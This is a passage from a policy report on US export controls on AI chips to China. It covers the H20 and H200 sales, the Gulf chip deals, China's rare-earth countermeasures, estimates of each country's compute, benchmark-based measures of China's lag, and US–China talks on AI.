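American companies benefit as well. Thinking Machines, an American lab, used answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its Inkling model, according to *America's Open-Model Paradox* by the investment firm Sequoia Capital. Sequoia points out that the lab could lawfully learn from a Chinese open model but not from GPT or Claude. Some Chinese distillation of American models is legitimate too. The agencies' list of models that Moonshot distilled includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert expects open models to become more important as teachers. Better policing of American accounts would then matter less, because a lab could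 get much of the same training material from an open model on its own servers.

### What the leader does with the same methods

In the example at the start, the follower reached 64% of the leader's effective compute. If the leader then adopts the follower's software and algorithm, the share drops to 33%. If the leader also trains for 150 days, the share returns to 20%. DeepSeek publishes its methods in detail, so American labs can use them at once, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep most of theirs secret.

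A lab with more chips can also run more experiments, so it is likely to find more new methods. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models came from Google and OpenAI, which had plenty of compute. Scarcity gives engineers a stronger reason to economise, and some of their savings help them more than their rivals. For example, a method for hiding slow links is of little use to a lab with fast links. Such methods can partly make up for worse chips, but not for having a fifth as many.

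Bengio and colleagues' survey puts growth at about fivefold a year for compute and two- to sixfold for algorithms. At those rates, a follower that always has a fifth of the leader's compute and learns every method immediately would stay roughly six to eight months behind. If its compute grew only threefold a year, the lag would reach nine to fourteen months after two years, even if it still learned every method immediately.

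The follower still reaches each fixed level of capability, and for some purposes that is enough. A hacking group needs a model that can finish the attack, whether or not American labs have a better one by then. The delay gives defenders time to find and repair the flaws first.

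## Selling chips on conditions, and China's countermeasures

The United States can also sell chips to a foreign state's AI programme on its own terms. It can withhold its best chips and offer weaker ones, or offer good chips in return for promises about security and use. It has tried both with China and gained little, but the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia accepted American terms.

### Would China stay dependent?

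Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, explained the idea in July 2025, saying that Chinese developers should get "addicted" to American technology. Developers who have tuned their software for CUDA keep buying Nvidia's chips. Huawei loses customers whose complaints and bug reports would help it improve. Washington can still cut off the supply later. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made the commercial argument in April 2026, when he called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

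Opponents reply that computing power is useful whoever made the chip. If Washington blocked further H200 sales to a Chinese lab, the lab would keep its trained models, and the chips it already owned would run for years. Dependence therefore gives Washington some power over future supply but almost none over chips already sold. The Chinese government can also limit the dependence. Tang and Tran expect it to use the H200 temporarily to ease the shortage while Chinese factories expand.

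Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, called the decision to sell the H200 "nuts". He and Tal Feldman have argued that the right policy depends largely on whether AI is accelerating towards superintelligence, meaning systems far better than people at all mental work. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) agreed, but argued in February that progress had stalled, which made strict controls hard to justify. That argument looks weaker now, because Anthropic announced Mythos in April and models have kept improving quickly. The paper also argued that Chinese companies will fill the gap if American companies can't sell their better chips in China, a point that doesn't depend on whether progress has stalled.

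### The H20 and the H200

The first test was the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia designed to fit the 2023 limits. The administration stopped its sale to China in April 2025, then said in July that it would allow sales again. In August, Nvidia and its American rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales. The agreement raised legal problems because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for licence applications.

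At the end of July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained back doors, which Nvidia denied. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, a tiny fraction of its earlier sales in China.

Trump offered a much better chip, the H200, on 8 December 2025, after meeting Xi Jinping in South Korea that October. Approved Chinese customers could buy it, and the US government would take 25%. BIS published the terms in January 2026. This time the chips had to travel from Taiwan through a testing laboratory in the United States, so that the government could charge the 25% as an import tariff. Brookings notes that some commentators still consider the charge an illegal licence fee.

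Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the new policy would let China buy just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips its own factories were expected to make in 2026. By May, Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

This time the Chinese government delayed the chips. In July, The Information reported that officials had told companies they could buy limited numbers for training models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, and should use Chinese chips to run the models. The first deliveries came in August. American licences allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Hong Kong, the obvious place to keep them, doesn't have the electricity to run them, according to Tom's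 Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong by early November, according to two unnamed people cited in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so the chips waiting there had already cleared American controls.

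On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no plans to resume. It gave no reason. It had sold $2.4 billion worth of them in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Those sales seem too small to account for the reported stockpile. At an assumed $25,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy 96,000 H200s, while the 600,000 in the stockpile would cost $15 billion. Nvidia may have recorded other sales earlier, some chips may have reached Hong Kong by other routes, or Reuters' sources may have overestimated the stockpile.

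Chinese companies still wanted the chips. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (over $800,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weak enough to comply with the export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. If Nvidia delivers those cards, the older approach of selling chips below a fixed limit will have brought in far more money than the H200 deal. The orders also support Lutnick's view that Chinese developers find American chips hard to give up, although the Chinese government can overrule those developers and has done so.

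### Promises that nobody can check

Some of the H200 conditions protect American customers, and others are meant to keep the chips away from the Chinese military. BIS can check compliance with the customer protections much more easily.

| Condition | Where BIS would find the evidence |
|---|---|
| China gets at most half as many of these chips as American customers | Nvidia's sales records |
| Sales don't delay American orders or take factory capacity from them | Order books at Nvidia and TSMC |
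| The chips go through an American laboratory and incur the tariff | Laboratory and customs records in the United States |
| The buyer doesn't resell the chips or let the military use them | Inside China |
| No unapproved customers use the chips remotely | Inside China |

American officials have to arrange visits to Chinese data centres through China's commerce ministry, under a 2004 understanding between the two governments, so the operator usually has warning. Even an honest tour wouldn't show who used the chips, because a cloud company could rent the same ones to a bank and a missile designer on the same day. Tang and Tran add that shell companies can hide the real user, and that military-civil fusion makes it hard to tell civilian customers from military ones.

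The location checks described earlier wouldn't help much. They could show that a chip had left China, but a chip that moved from Alibaba to an army institute would still be in the country where BIS had licensed it. In early 2026, Nvidia's location software also seemed to work only on newer Blackwell chips, which the company couldn't legally sell to China.

BIS could make sales safer by demanding more, such as a record of every job the chips run. But Chinese officials already suspect American chips of spying, and chips that reported to Washington would confirm that suspicion and make China less likely to stay dependent on them. Tang and Tran similarly argue that conditions in general can push China towards its own chips sooner.

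A threat to refuse future licences could still make a large company careful, since Alibaba has more to lose than a smuggler. The threat only works if BIS is willing to refuse. In November 2026, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. The government also earns money from each approval. A quarter share of $2.4 billion would be $600 million, about three times BIS's 2025 budget.

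### What the AI OVERWATCH Act would change

Congress may soon write part of this policy into law. The AI OVERWATCH Act, sponsored in the Senate by Indiana Republican Jim Banks, is in the negotiated text of the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include it. The defence bill was not yet law on 9 December.

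The act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months. BIS already refuses those sales, but it could reverse that policy without Congress's approval. For weaker chips such as the H200, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that the exports wouldn't reduce American supply, break the rules on users or give unauthorised people remote access. The department would also have to license each export individually, as WBIW's *Banks secures inclusion of his Overwatch Act in NDAA* (2026) explains.

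Certification would make someone in the department answerable to Congress for a claim that is hard to verify, which might slow approvals or make officials insist on better evidence. It wouldn't give BIS any new way to check what happens inside a Chinese data centre. An earlier House version would have gone further by letting Congress block individual sales, much as it can with arms exports. That power does not appear in Banks's summary of the negotiated version.

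### Why the Gulf states agreed

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia also run state-led AI programmes, and neither is a democracy. The UAE's national security adviser chairs G42, the country's main AI company. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, which was founded in May 2025 with the crown prince as chairman. Exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to either country since October 2023, and both are still in the country groups that Morrison Foerster lists for the November 2026 rule.

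American officials worried about G42's links with Huawei. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems, and its investment arm sold its shares in ByteDance and other Chinese companies. The deal came with security assurances to the American and Emirati governments.

Trump offered much more during his visit in May 2025. The American and UAE governments announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, which G42 would build and American companies would largely operate. Under the preliminary terms that Reuters reported, the UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. In return, the UAE promised to invest in American data centres at least as large as those in the UAE and to tighten its rules against diversion. Saudi Arabia's first order was for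 18,000 Blackwell chips for Humain, though Nvidia spoke of supplying several hundred thousand over five years.

The licences came slowly. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. For G42, that was about a third of its yearly share under the preliminary terms. American companies in the Gulf, including Microsoft, got separate licences. The first 200 megawatts of the Abu Dhabi campus, 4% of the planned capacity, were due in 2026.

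American leverage worked better in the Gulf than in China because the Gulf states had no chip industry to protect and no good alternative supplier, as Huawei could barely meet demand in China. The Gulf states also rely on the United States for weapons and protection, so buying American chips added to a dependence they already accepted. China, by contrast, had Huawei and a long-standing policy of reducing its reliance on American technology.

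The conditions are also easier to enforce in the Gulf. If Microsoft runs the data centre, its staff can see who rents the servers, and they are subject to American law. Washington can also withhold the next batch of chips while most of the campus has yet to be built. G42's own data centres are harder to monitor, and some American officials feared that chips or computing time would leak to China.

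The United States asked the Gulf states to keep Chinese companies out, protect the chips and invest in America, all of which they could do without much difficulty. It didn't ask the UAE to limit its domestic surveillance or let outsiders test its military AI. The deals are therefore good evidence that offering chips can get a government to change suppliers, but weak evidence that it can get a government to restrain its use of AI.

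### China's own controls

China has increasingly responded to American restrictions by restricting its own exports of rare earths and other metals. It refines around 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in strong magnets, which go into electric cars, missiles and chipmaking machines.

| Date | American measure | Chinese reply | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Controls on HBM; 140 names added to the Entity List | A ban on sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States; an antitrust inquiry into Nvidia | China suspended the ban in November 2025 |
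| April 2025 | Very high tariffs | Export licences for seven rare earths and their magnets | China agreed to issue licences faster; Washington lifted new limits on chip-design software and allowed H20 sales |
| September 2025 | Restrictions on companies at least half owned by listed ones | Licences for five more rare earths, and for foreign goods containing Chinese ones | Both sides suspended these measures for a year |

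The April licences soon disrupted production. In May 2025, Ford closed a Chicago car factory for a week because it was short of magnets. Lutnick later said the H20 decision had been part of a deal over magnets, although American officials had long presented chip controls as a matter of security, not trade.

The October 2025 rules resembled the American foreign direct product rule. A foreign company would have needed China's permission to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% or more of their value. Officials would have reviewed case by case any applications involving advanced chips or AI with potential military uses. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff, and the two governments backed down three weeks later. China still required licences for the first seven rare earths it had restricted.

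Beijing has also targeted American chip companies. In 2023 it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying products from the memory maker Micron. In September 2025, during trade talks in Madrid, its market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken antitrust law. It then opened an inquiry into Qualcomm, which makes phone chips. According to the White House, China agreed in the November truce to end its investigations of American chip companies. Their timing and their inclusion in the truce make these investigations look more like bargaining tools than law enforcement.

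### Does trading a control weaken it?

Chatham House argues that Washington's shifting policy gives allies "the worst of both worlds", because they can't plan around either strict controls or open trade. This matters most for the Netherlands and Japan, as the Dutch complaints about Nvidia's sales to China show. Since Washington suspended the rule on subsidiaries, China may also reasonably conclude that new American controls will be temporary if it retaliates hard enough.

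A country should be willing to trade away an export control, because it gets no concessions for one it will never relax. In 2025 American factories needed magnets, and Washington helped to get them by lifting its limits on chip-design software. The chance of a trade also gives the other government a reason to hold back its own measures.

Both arguments have some merit, but the two governments weren't trading equivalent things. A delivered H200 works for years and Washington can't take it back, whereas a factory uses up its magnets in weeks or months and China can stop the next shipment at any time. If a truce collapses after such an exchange, China keeps the chips and the United States soon needs more magnets. Washington would do better to offer concessions in small batches or as rented computing power.

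It also matters whether the other government wants what Washington is offering. Chinese officials left most of the H200s in Hong Kong. But in August 2025 the Financial Times reported that they had asked for looser controls on high-bandwidth memory. Loosening those controls would probably have won a larger concession, although it would also have eased Huawei's main bottleneck.

Distrust of this bargaining is one reason Congress wants fixed rules. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that Senate Democrats pressed Trump on his dealings with Xi when the two leaders met in September 2026. Many Republicans support the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would stop Trump from offering China Blackwell chips for at least 18 months and so make that control more credible. He could still offer H200s, memory and a longer suspension of the rule on subsidiaries.

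## How far the controls have held the programmes back

American companies own well over ten times as much AI computing power as Chinese ones, but China's best models trail the best American models by only months. Researchers can measure both gaps at least roughly, but it is much harder to work out how much of either gap the controls caused.

### Who has the computing power

How far the controls have held back a country's AI programme depends on whether one counts the chips its companies make, own or can use. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with as much computing power as 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia to produce 5.9 million, equal to 23 million H100s. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Broadcom, another American supplier, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in Google-designed chips between July and September 2026, more than twice Huawei's expected output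 for the whole year.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates who owns the world's AI chips by dividing sales among buyers, using company accounts, analysts' figures and research on data centres. It estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the total at the end of 2025, and that their share had been falling. That figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. ChinaTalk includes both and estimates that Chinese users have access to the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s (range 1.8 to 4.8 million).

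| What is counted | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Production in 2026, in H100-equivalents | 23 million (Nvidia alone) | 880,000 (Huawei alone) |
| Location of computing power added since 2022 | 72% | About 10% |
| Ownership at the end of 2025 | Over 70% (five largest companies) | Just over 5% |
| Available to users, including smuggled and rented chips | No comparable figure | About 12% |

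The location figures come from Epoch AI's analysis of customs records and include chips that China makes itself. An older count of known computing clusters put China's share at 15% in May 2025. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats Chinese cluster data as a lower bound, because the data cover only verified systems and China discloses little.

These estimates also give a rough idea of how many chips China rents abroad. The world had the equivalent of about 20 million H100s in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so a 5% share is about 1 million. Smuggling adds about 660,000 by Epoch AI's median estimate. That leaves about 1.1 million of ChinaTalk's 2.8 million for rented chips. The estimates refer to different dates and have wide margins of error, so the true figure could easily be half or double that.

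### Has China been denied anything?

The controls haven't kept China from reaching any general level of AI capability for long. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into a single score. By that measure, American companies have built every leading model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

Hacking tests of Kimi K3, which the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran in July 2026, provide better evidence of temporary denial. The browser test covered 41 real flaws in Google's Chrome. The most serious possible result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 never achieved this, while the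 strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

K3 may not have reached that ability yet. On average, it got six steps further into the simulated attack than Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released a month earlier.

### Measuring the delay

CAISI's broadest published comparison covers DeepSeek's V4 Pro. It used 16 sets of tests and 35 models, and combined the results with a method that psychologists developed for school exams. The method gives each model *i* a capability score θ and each task *j* a difficulty score δ, then finds the scores that best fit the results:

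Chance that model *i* solves task *j* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. CAISI (2026) gave V4 Pro 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260, on a scale where each extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success on a task by ten. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

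The individual results vary a lot. The table adds GLM-5.2, which CAISI tested later.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 39% | 71% |
| Rewriting a program in another language (PortBench) | 44% | 42% | 78% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | Not given | 79% |
| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 75% | 81% |
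| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| School mathematics competition (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 96% | 96% |

The mathematics test can't separate the models because they all solve nearly every problem. The differences are much larger on PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which aren't public. Developers can train on public tests, either deliberately or because the answers have spread across the internet, so private tests are usually a better check. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro appeared only about two months behind. CAISI's estimate is more believable because it committed to its tests before it saw the results.

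Later Chinese models came closer to US ones. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model level with GPT-5.2 overall and with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in hacking. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), the independent blogger scaling01 calculated a preliminary score for Kimi K3 on Epoch AI's index and compared it with a score from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

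| Chinese model | Basis of the comparison | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | CAISI's tests | About 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's own tests | About 2 |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | CAISI's tests overall | About 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI's hacking tests | About 4 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Epoch AI's index | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis's index | 1.2 to 1.6 |

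The choice of tests can therefore matter more than the choice of Chinese model. Artificial Analysis gives a lot of weight to agent tasks and short programming jobs, where Chinese labs do well, while CAISI gives equal weight to five fields. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls, so it has an institutional interest in its results. Because DeepSeek and Z.ai publish their model weights, outsiders can check some of CAISI's work, but they can't repeat its private tests.

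Comparing release dates understates the gap if American labs hold finished models back for longer than Chinese labs do. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Past and projected gaps also differ. K3 matched the level American models had reached about five months earlier, but scaling01's trend lines suggest that Chinese models won't match Mythos Preview until about March 2027, eleven months after its release.

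Chinese commentators often quote the gap as a percentage. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that the gap fell from 15% early in the year to about 3% by October. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reports that Stanford University's annual AI survey had already put it at 2.7% in March, so the two estimates must measure different things. A small gap near the top of a scale can also hide a large difference in error rates. GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by about five points on the science test, but V4 Pro gets more than twice as many questions wrong.

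### A simple model of delay

Suppose export controls divide a rival's computing power by *k*, and that the amount used for the best models grows by a factor *g* each year with or without the controls. The rival reaches the level it would otherwise have had today once growth has made up for the cut, which happens when *g* multiplied by itself for *t* years equals *k*:

Delay in years = ln *k* ÷ ln *g*

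If the controls cut computing power tenfold and it grows fourfold a year, the delay is about 20 months (ln 10 ÷ ln 4 = 1.66 years). Slower growth makes the delay longer, because the rival needs more time to make up the same cut. At the 3.3-fold yearly growth that Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives for notable models, the delay is 23 months. At 2.5-fold, Epoch AI's figure for the growth in computing power sold each quarter, it is 30 months.

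Better algorithms and smuggled or rented chips shorten the delay. The next table assumes that better algorithms triple what a chip can achieve each year and that the rival learns them immediately. It then adds smuggled and rented chips in the proportions estimated above.

| Assumption added | *k* | Yearly growth | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold cut in computing power | 10 | 4 | 20 months |
| Algorithms three times as efficient each year | 10 | 12 | 11 months |
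| Smuggled chips | 6.0 | 12 | 9 months |
| Rented chips | 3.6 | 12 | 6 months |

The last result is close to the measured gaps, but that is partly luck. The tenfold cut is invented, and the tests measure China's lag behind the United States, not its lag behind where it would be without controls.

The formula also does badly with individual training runs, because their size is a poor guide to the quality of the model. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, is 5 × 10^26 operations, about 120 times its estimate of 4.2 × 10^24 for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. With twelvefold yearly growth, the formula predicts a gap of 23 months, but Kimi came out four months after Grok and scored 145 on Epoch AI's index, compared with Grok's 147. Moonshot may have had better methods, learned from other companies' models or wasted less computing power.

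The gap could still grow, because *k* can change. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to be about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei must rely on Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory.

### Limits on scale

The controls seem to have had more effect on how much AI China can run. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images, cooling equipment and company statements to estimate that Huawei's Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s. That is 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. According to Epoch AI, the record for a single site was about 80,000 H100 equivalents in August 2024 and has since doubled every seven months. By this measure Horinger is more than two years behind, though China may have larger sites that outsiders have not identified.

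Chinese labs have also rationed their services, but a shortage of capacity isn't enough to show that export controls are to blame, because American companies ration too. In February 2025 DeepSeek stopped taking new payments from developers for almost three weeks because it was short of server capacity. In January 2026 Z.ai cut daily sales of its programming subscription to a fifth of their previous level. In the United States, Anthropic introduced weekly limits for its heaviest users in August 2025.

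Company spending is better evidence. Tencent said in November 2025 that it would spend less on equipment that year than planned because of the supply of AI chips. Its American competitors were raising their budgets at the time. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

In January 2026, Bloomberg reported a similar complaint from Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models. Lin said serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could put huge amounts into research. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American labs within three to five years at under 20%. Other Chinese technology leaders were cautious about the computing gap that month, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026).

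Executives may exaggerate a shortage to win state support or lower investors' expectations. But even China Daily, a state newspaper with an incentive to report Chinese success, quotes the Tsinghua University computer scientist Tang Jie as saying that China still has to catch up in high-end chips.

The complaints became more urgent after Washington restricted overseas rentals in November 2026 and American labs tightened their defences against distillation. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to at least twelve if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each release takes a fixed amount of computing, about half of Moonshot's computing would be abroad. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall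 behind* that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind.

The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) blames the new measures for delays to Z.ai's GLM-5.5, among other models. The report appeared a week after the rental rule took effect, and existing data centres have until February 2027 to comply. The rule may have disrupted Z.ai's plans for new capacity, but it can hardly have reduced the company's existing capacity much by the time the report appeared.

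Limiting China's access to chips doesn't limit the use of Chinese models elsewhere. In the 30 days to early October 2026, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. It handled about 85 trillion tokens. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that Western hardware still generated most of DeepSeek's tokens. Chinese companies earn relatively little from this popularity. Epoch AI estimates that the six leading ones earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, partly because they charge so little.

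### What would have happened without the controls?

None of these measurements shows what China would have achieved with free access to chips and machines. Chris Miller, the historian who wrote *Chip War*, argues that SMIC should be compared with what it would have become if it could have bought the best foreign equipment. Critics instead treat SMIC's improvement since the controls began as a sign that the controls have failed.

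SMIC's earlier record supports him. The company was closing the gap with TSMC until it reached the point where EUV machines matter most, and then the gap widened. SMIC began making 14-nanometre chips in 2019, about four years after TSMC reached the equivalent generation, and was selling 7-nanometre chips by 2021, about three years after TSMC. TSMC moved on to 5 nanometres in 2020 with EUV machines, which SMIC can't buy, and six years later SMIC still hasn't matched that process.

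EUV machines wouldn't have guaranteed SMIC's success, though. Intel could buy them and still fell years behind TSMC. Miller's argument is strong evidence that SMIC would be further ahead with EUV, but it doesn't show by how much.

The same problem is worse for AI models, because American labs also have more money and attract researchers from around the world. Some of the seven-month gap would probably exist without any controls. The November 2026 rule may provide a better test than any so far. If the controls matter, labs that relied heavily on overseas data centres should slow down in 2027 compared with Chinese labs that didn't.

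### What COCOM delayed

It is also unclear how far Western export restrictions, coordinated by a committee called COCOM, held back Soviet computing during the Cold War. In the late 1960s the Soviet Union decided to copy IBM's System/360 computers, which had gone on sale in 1965. The first Soviet copies entered production around 1972, when IBM was already selling the next generation. The restrictions made Western machines and parts harder to get, but Soviet factories also had poor quality control and no competitors. The restrictions probably lengthened a delay that would have happened anyway.

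A lot of restricted Western technology also reached the Soviet Union. In 1981 a KGB officer, Vladimir Vetrov, began giving French intelligence thousands of documents that revealed a large Soviet programme to acquire Western technology. Between 1982 and 1984 the Japanese company Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg sold a Leningrad shipyard milling machines and computer controls for making submarine propellers. American officials said the machines helped make Soviet submarines quieter, although the submarines had started to improve before the machines arrived.

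China is harder to restrict than the Soviet bloc was. An embargo on the Soviet bloc cost Western companies little because the bloc bought little from them, whereas China provides about a fifth of ASML's revenue. Chinese engineers can read most AI research as soon as it is published, and Chinese companies compete with one another in a way Soviet ministries never did. The United States has also lost COCOM's procedure for agreeing restrictions with its allies, though even that did not always keep the allies in agreement. They applied stricter controls to China than to the Soviet Union until 1957, when Britain ended the difference and others followed.

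### Russia, Iran and North Korea

Nobody has published comparable measurements for the other three countries. Huawei's Horinger site alone has roughly 80 times as much computing power as Russia hopes to have in its supercomputers by 2030. But in November 2025, eleven months after DeepSeek released V3, Sberbank published a model of similar size and design, with 702 billion weights. Sanctions have made large-scale AI harder for Russia without stopping it.

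In all three countries, the quality of the available models depends mostly on what others publish. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. A Russian or Iranian ministry with a few dozen good chips could run a model about that far behind the best closed ones, regardless of what its own researchers can build.

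### Three verdicts

The United States has an enormous lead in chips, but so far this has given American labs only a modest lead in model quality. Supporters believe the controls have given the country a decisive lead. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that Huawei has virtually no chance of catching up with Nvidia, and that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would have given it more computing power than it could make itself until at least 2028. The production figures support this. Those chips would have roughly doubled the computing power Chinese users already had. But in the model above, with twelvefold yearly growth, doubling a rival's computing power shortens the delay by only about three months.

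Opponents of the controls, who say they failed and created a competitor, are partly right. China has kept building good models, and Huawei has gained customers. But China is still short of computing power, as its own executives keep saying. A Huawei executive claimed in August 2025 that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Huawei did supply more computing power to China than Nvidia that year, at least on paper, but it can't meet demand at home and makes less than 4% as much as Nvidia worldwide.

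Others think the controls are justified only if very powerful AI is close. The value of a seven-month lead depends on how fast models improve. If the length of the tasks they can complete doubles every four months, as scaling01 estimates, a model seven months ahead can complete tasks more than three times as long. If AI also speeds up AI research, the lead becomes even more valuable. If progress stalls, Chinese models will catch up in quality.

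That argument is convincing about delay but not about limits on scale. A country with a tenth of its rival's chips can run fewer copies of the same model, so it can automate less work, search less software for flaws and analyse less intelligence. This disadvantage would matter even if models never improved again, though it would matter less each year as chips accumulated and running a model of that quality became cheaper.

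## Agreements between governments

Chip controls can delay a foreign AI programme or limit its size, but they can't make a government test its models before release or keep people in charge of its weapons. Only that government can do those things, so outsiders have to persuade it. The United States and China have held occasional official talks on AI since 2024. Governments also negotiate at the United Nations and at summits on military AI, and China has started international bodies of its own. These talks have produced very little that is legally binding.

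### Geneva and Lima

Presidents Biden and Xi decided in November 2023 to start an official dialogue on AI, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions. The two governments issued separate accounts of the talks and set no date for a second round.

The presidents got further in Lima that November, when they agreed, according to both governments' accounts, that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement, with no treaty and no means of verification. It also covered only the final decision. If an AI warning system wrongly reported incoming missiles and a president had ten minutes to respond, a human would still be making the decision, as the statement requires. The United States, Britain and France had made a broader promise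 in 2022, which also covers the steps that inform such a decision.

These gaps are more worrying because the United States, China and Russia are all modernising their nuclear arsenals. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball warns of a more dangerous era unless governments accept new restraints.

### From Beijing to Washington

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. A Chinese spokesman said they had agreed to hold talks between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promised a safety protocol and said the two sides could talk because America was "in the lead". But later that summer, Chinese commentators said Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, Asia Times reports.

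Anthropic's Mythos model probably mattered more than either side's pride, because worry about it gave Beijing a practical reason to discuss misuse and crisis communication. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee writes that Chinese officials first suspected Mythos was hype or a pretext for restricting Chinese access, but then began to worry that American companies could build powerful hacking tools, keep them from China and leave Chinese telephone networks and infrastructure exposed. Paul Triolo, another contributor, wants Washington to consider giving China some protection through defensive uses of such models.

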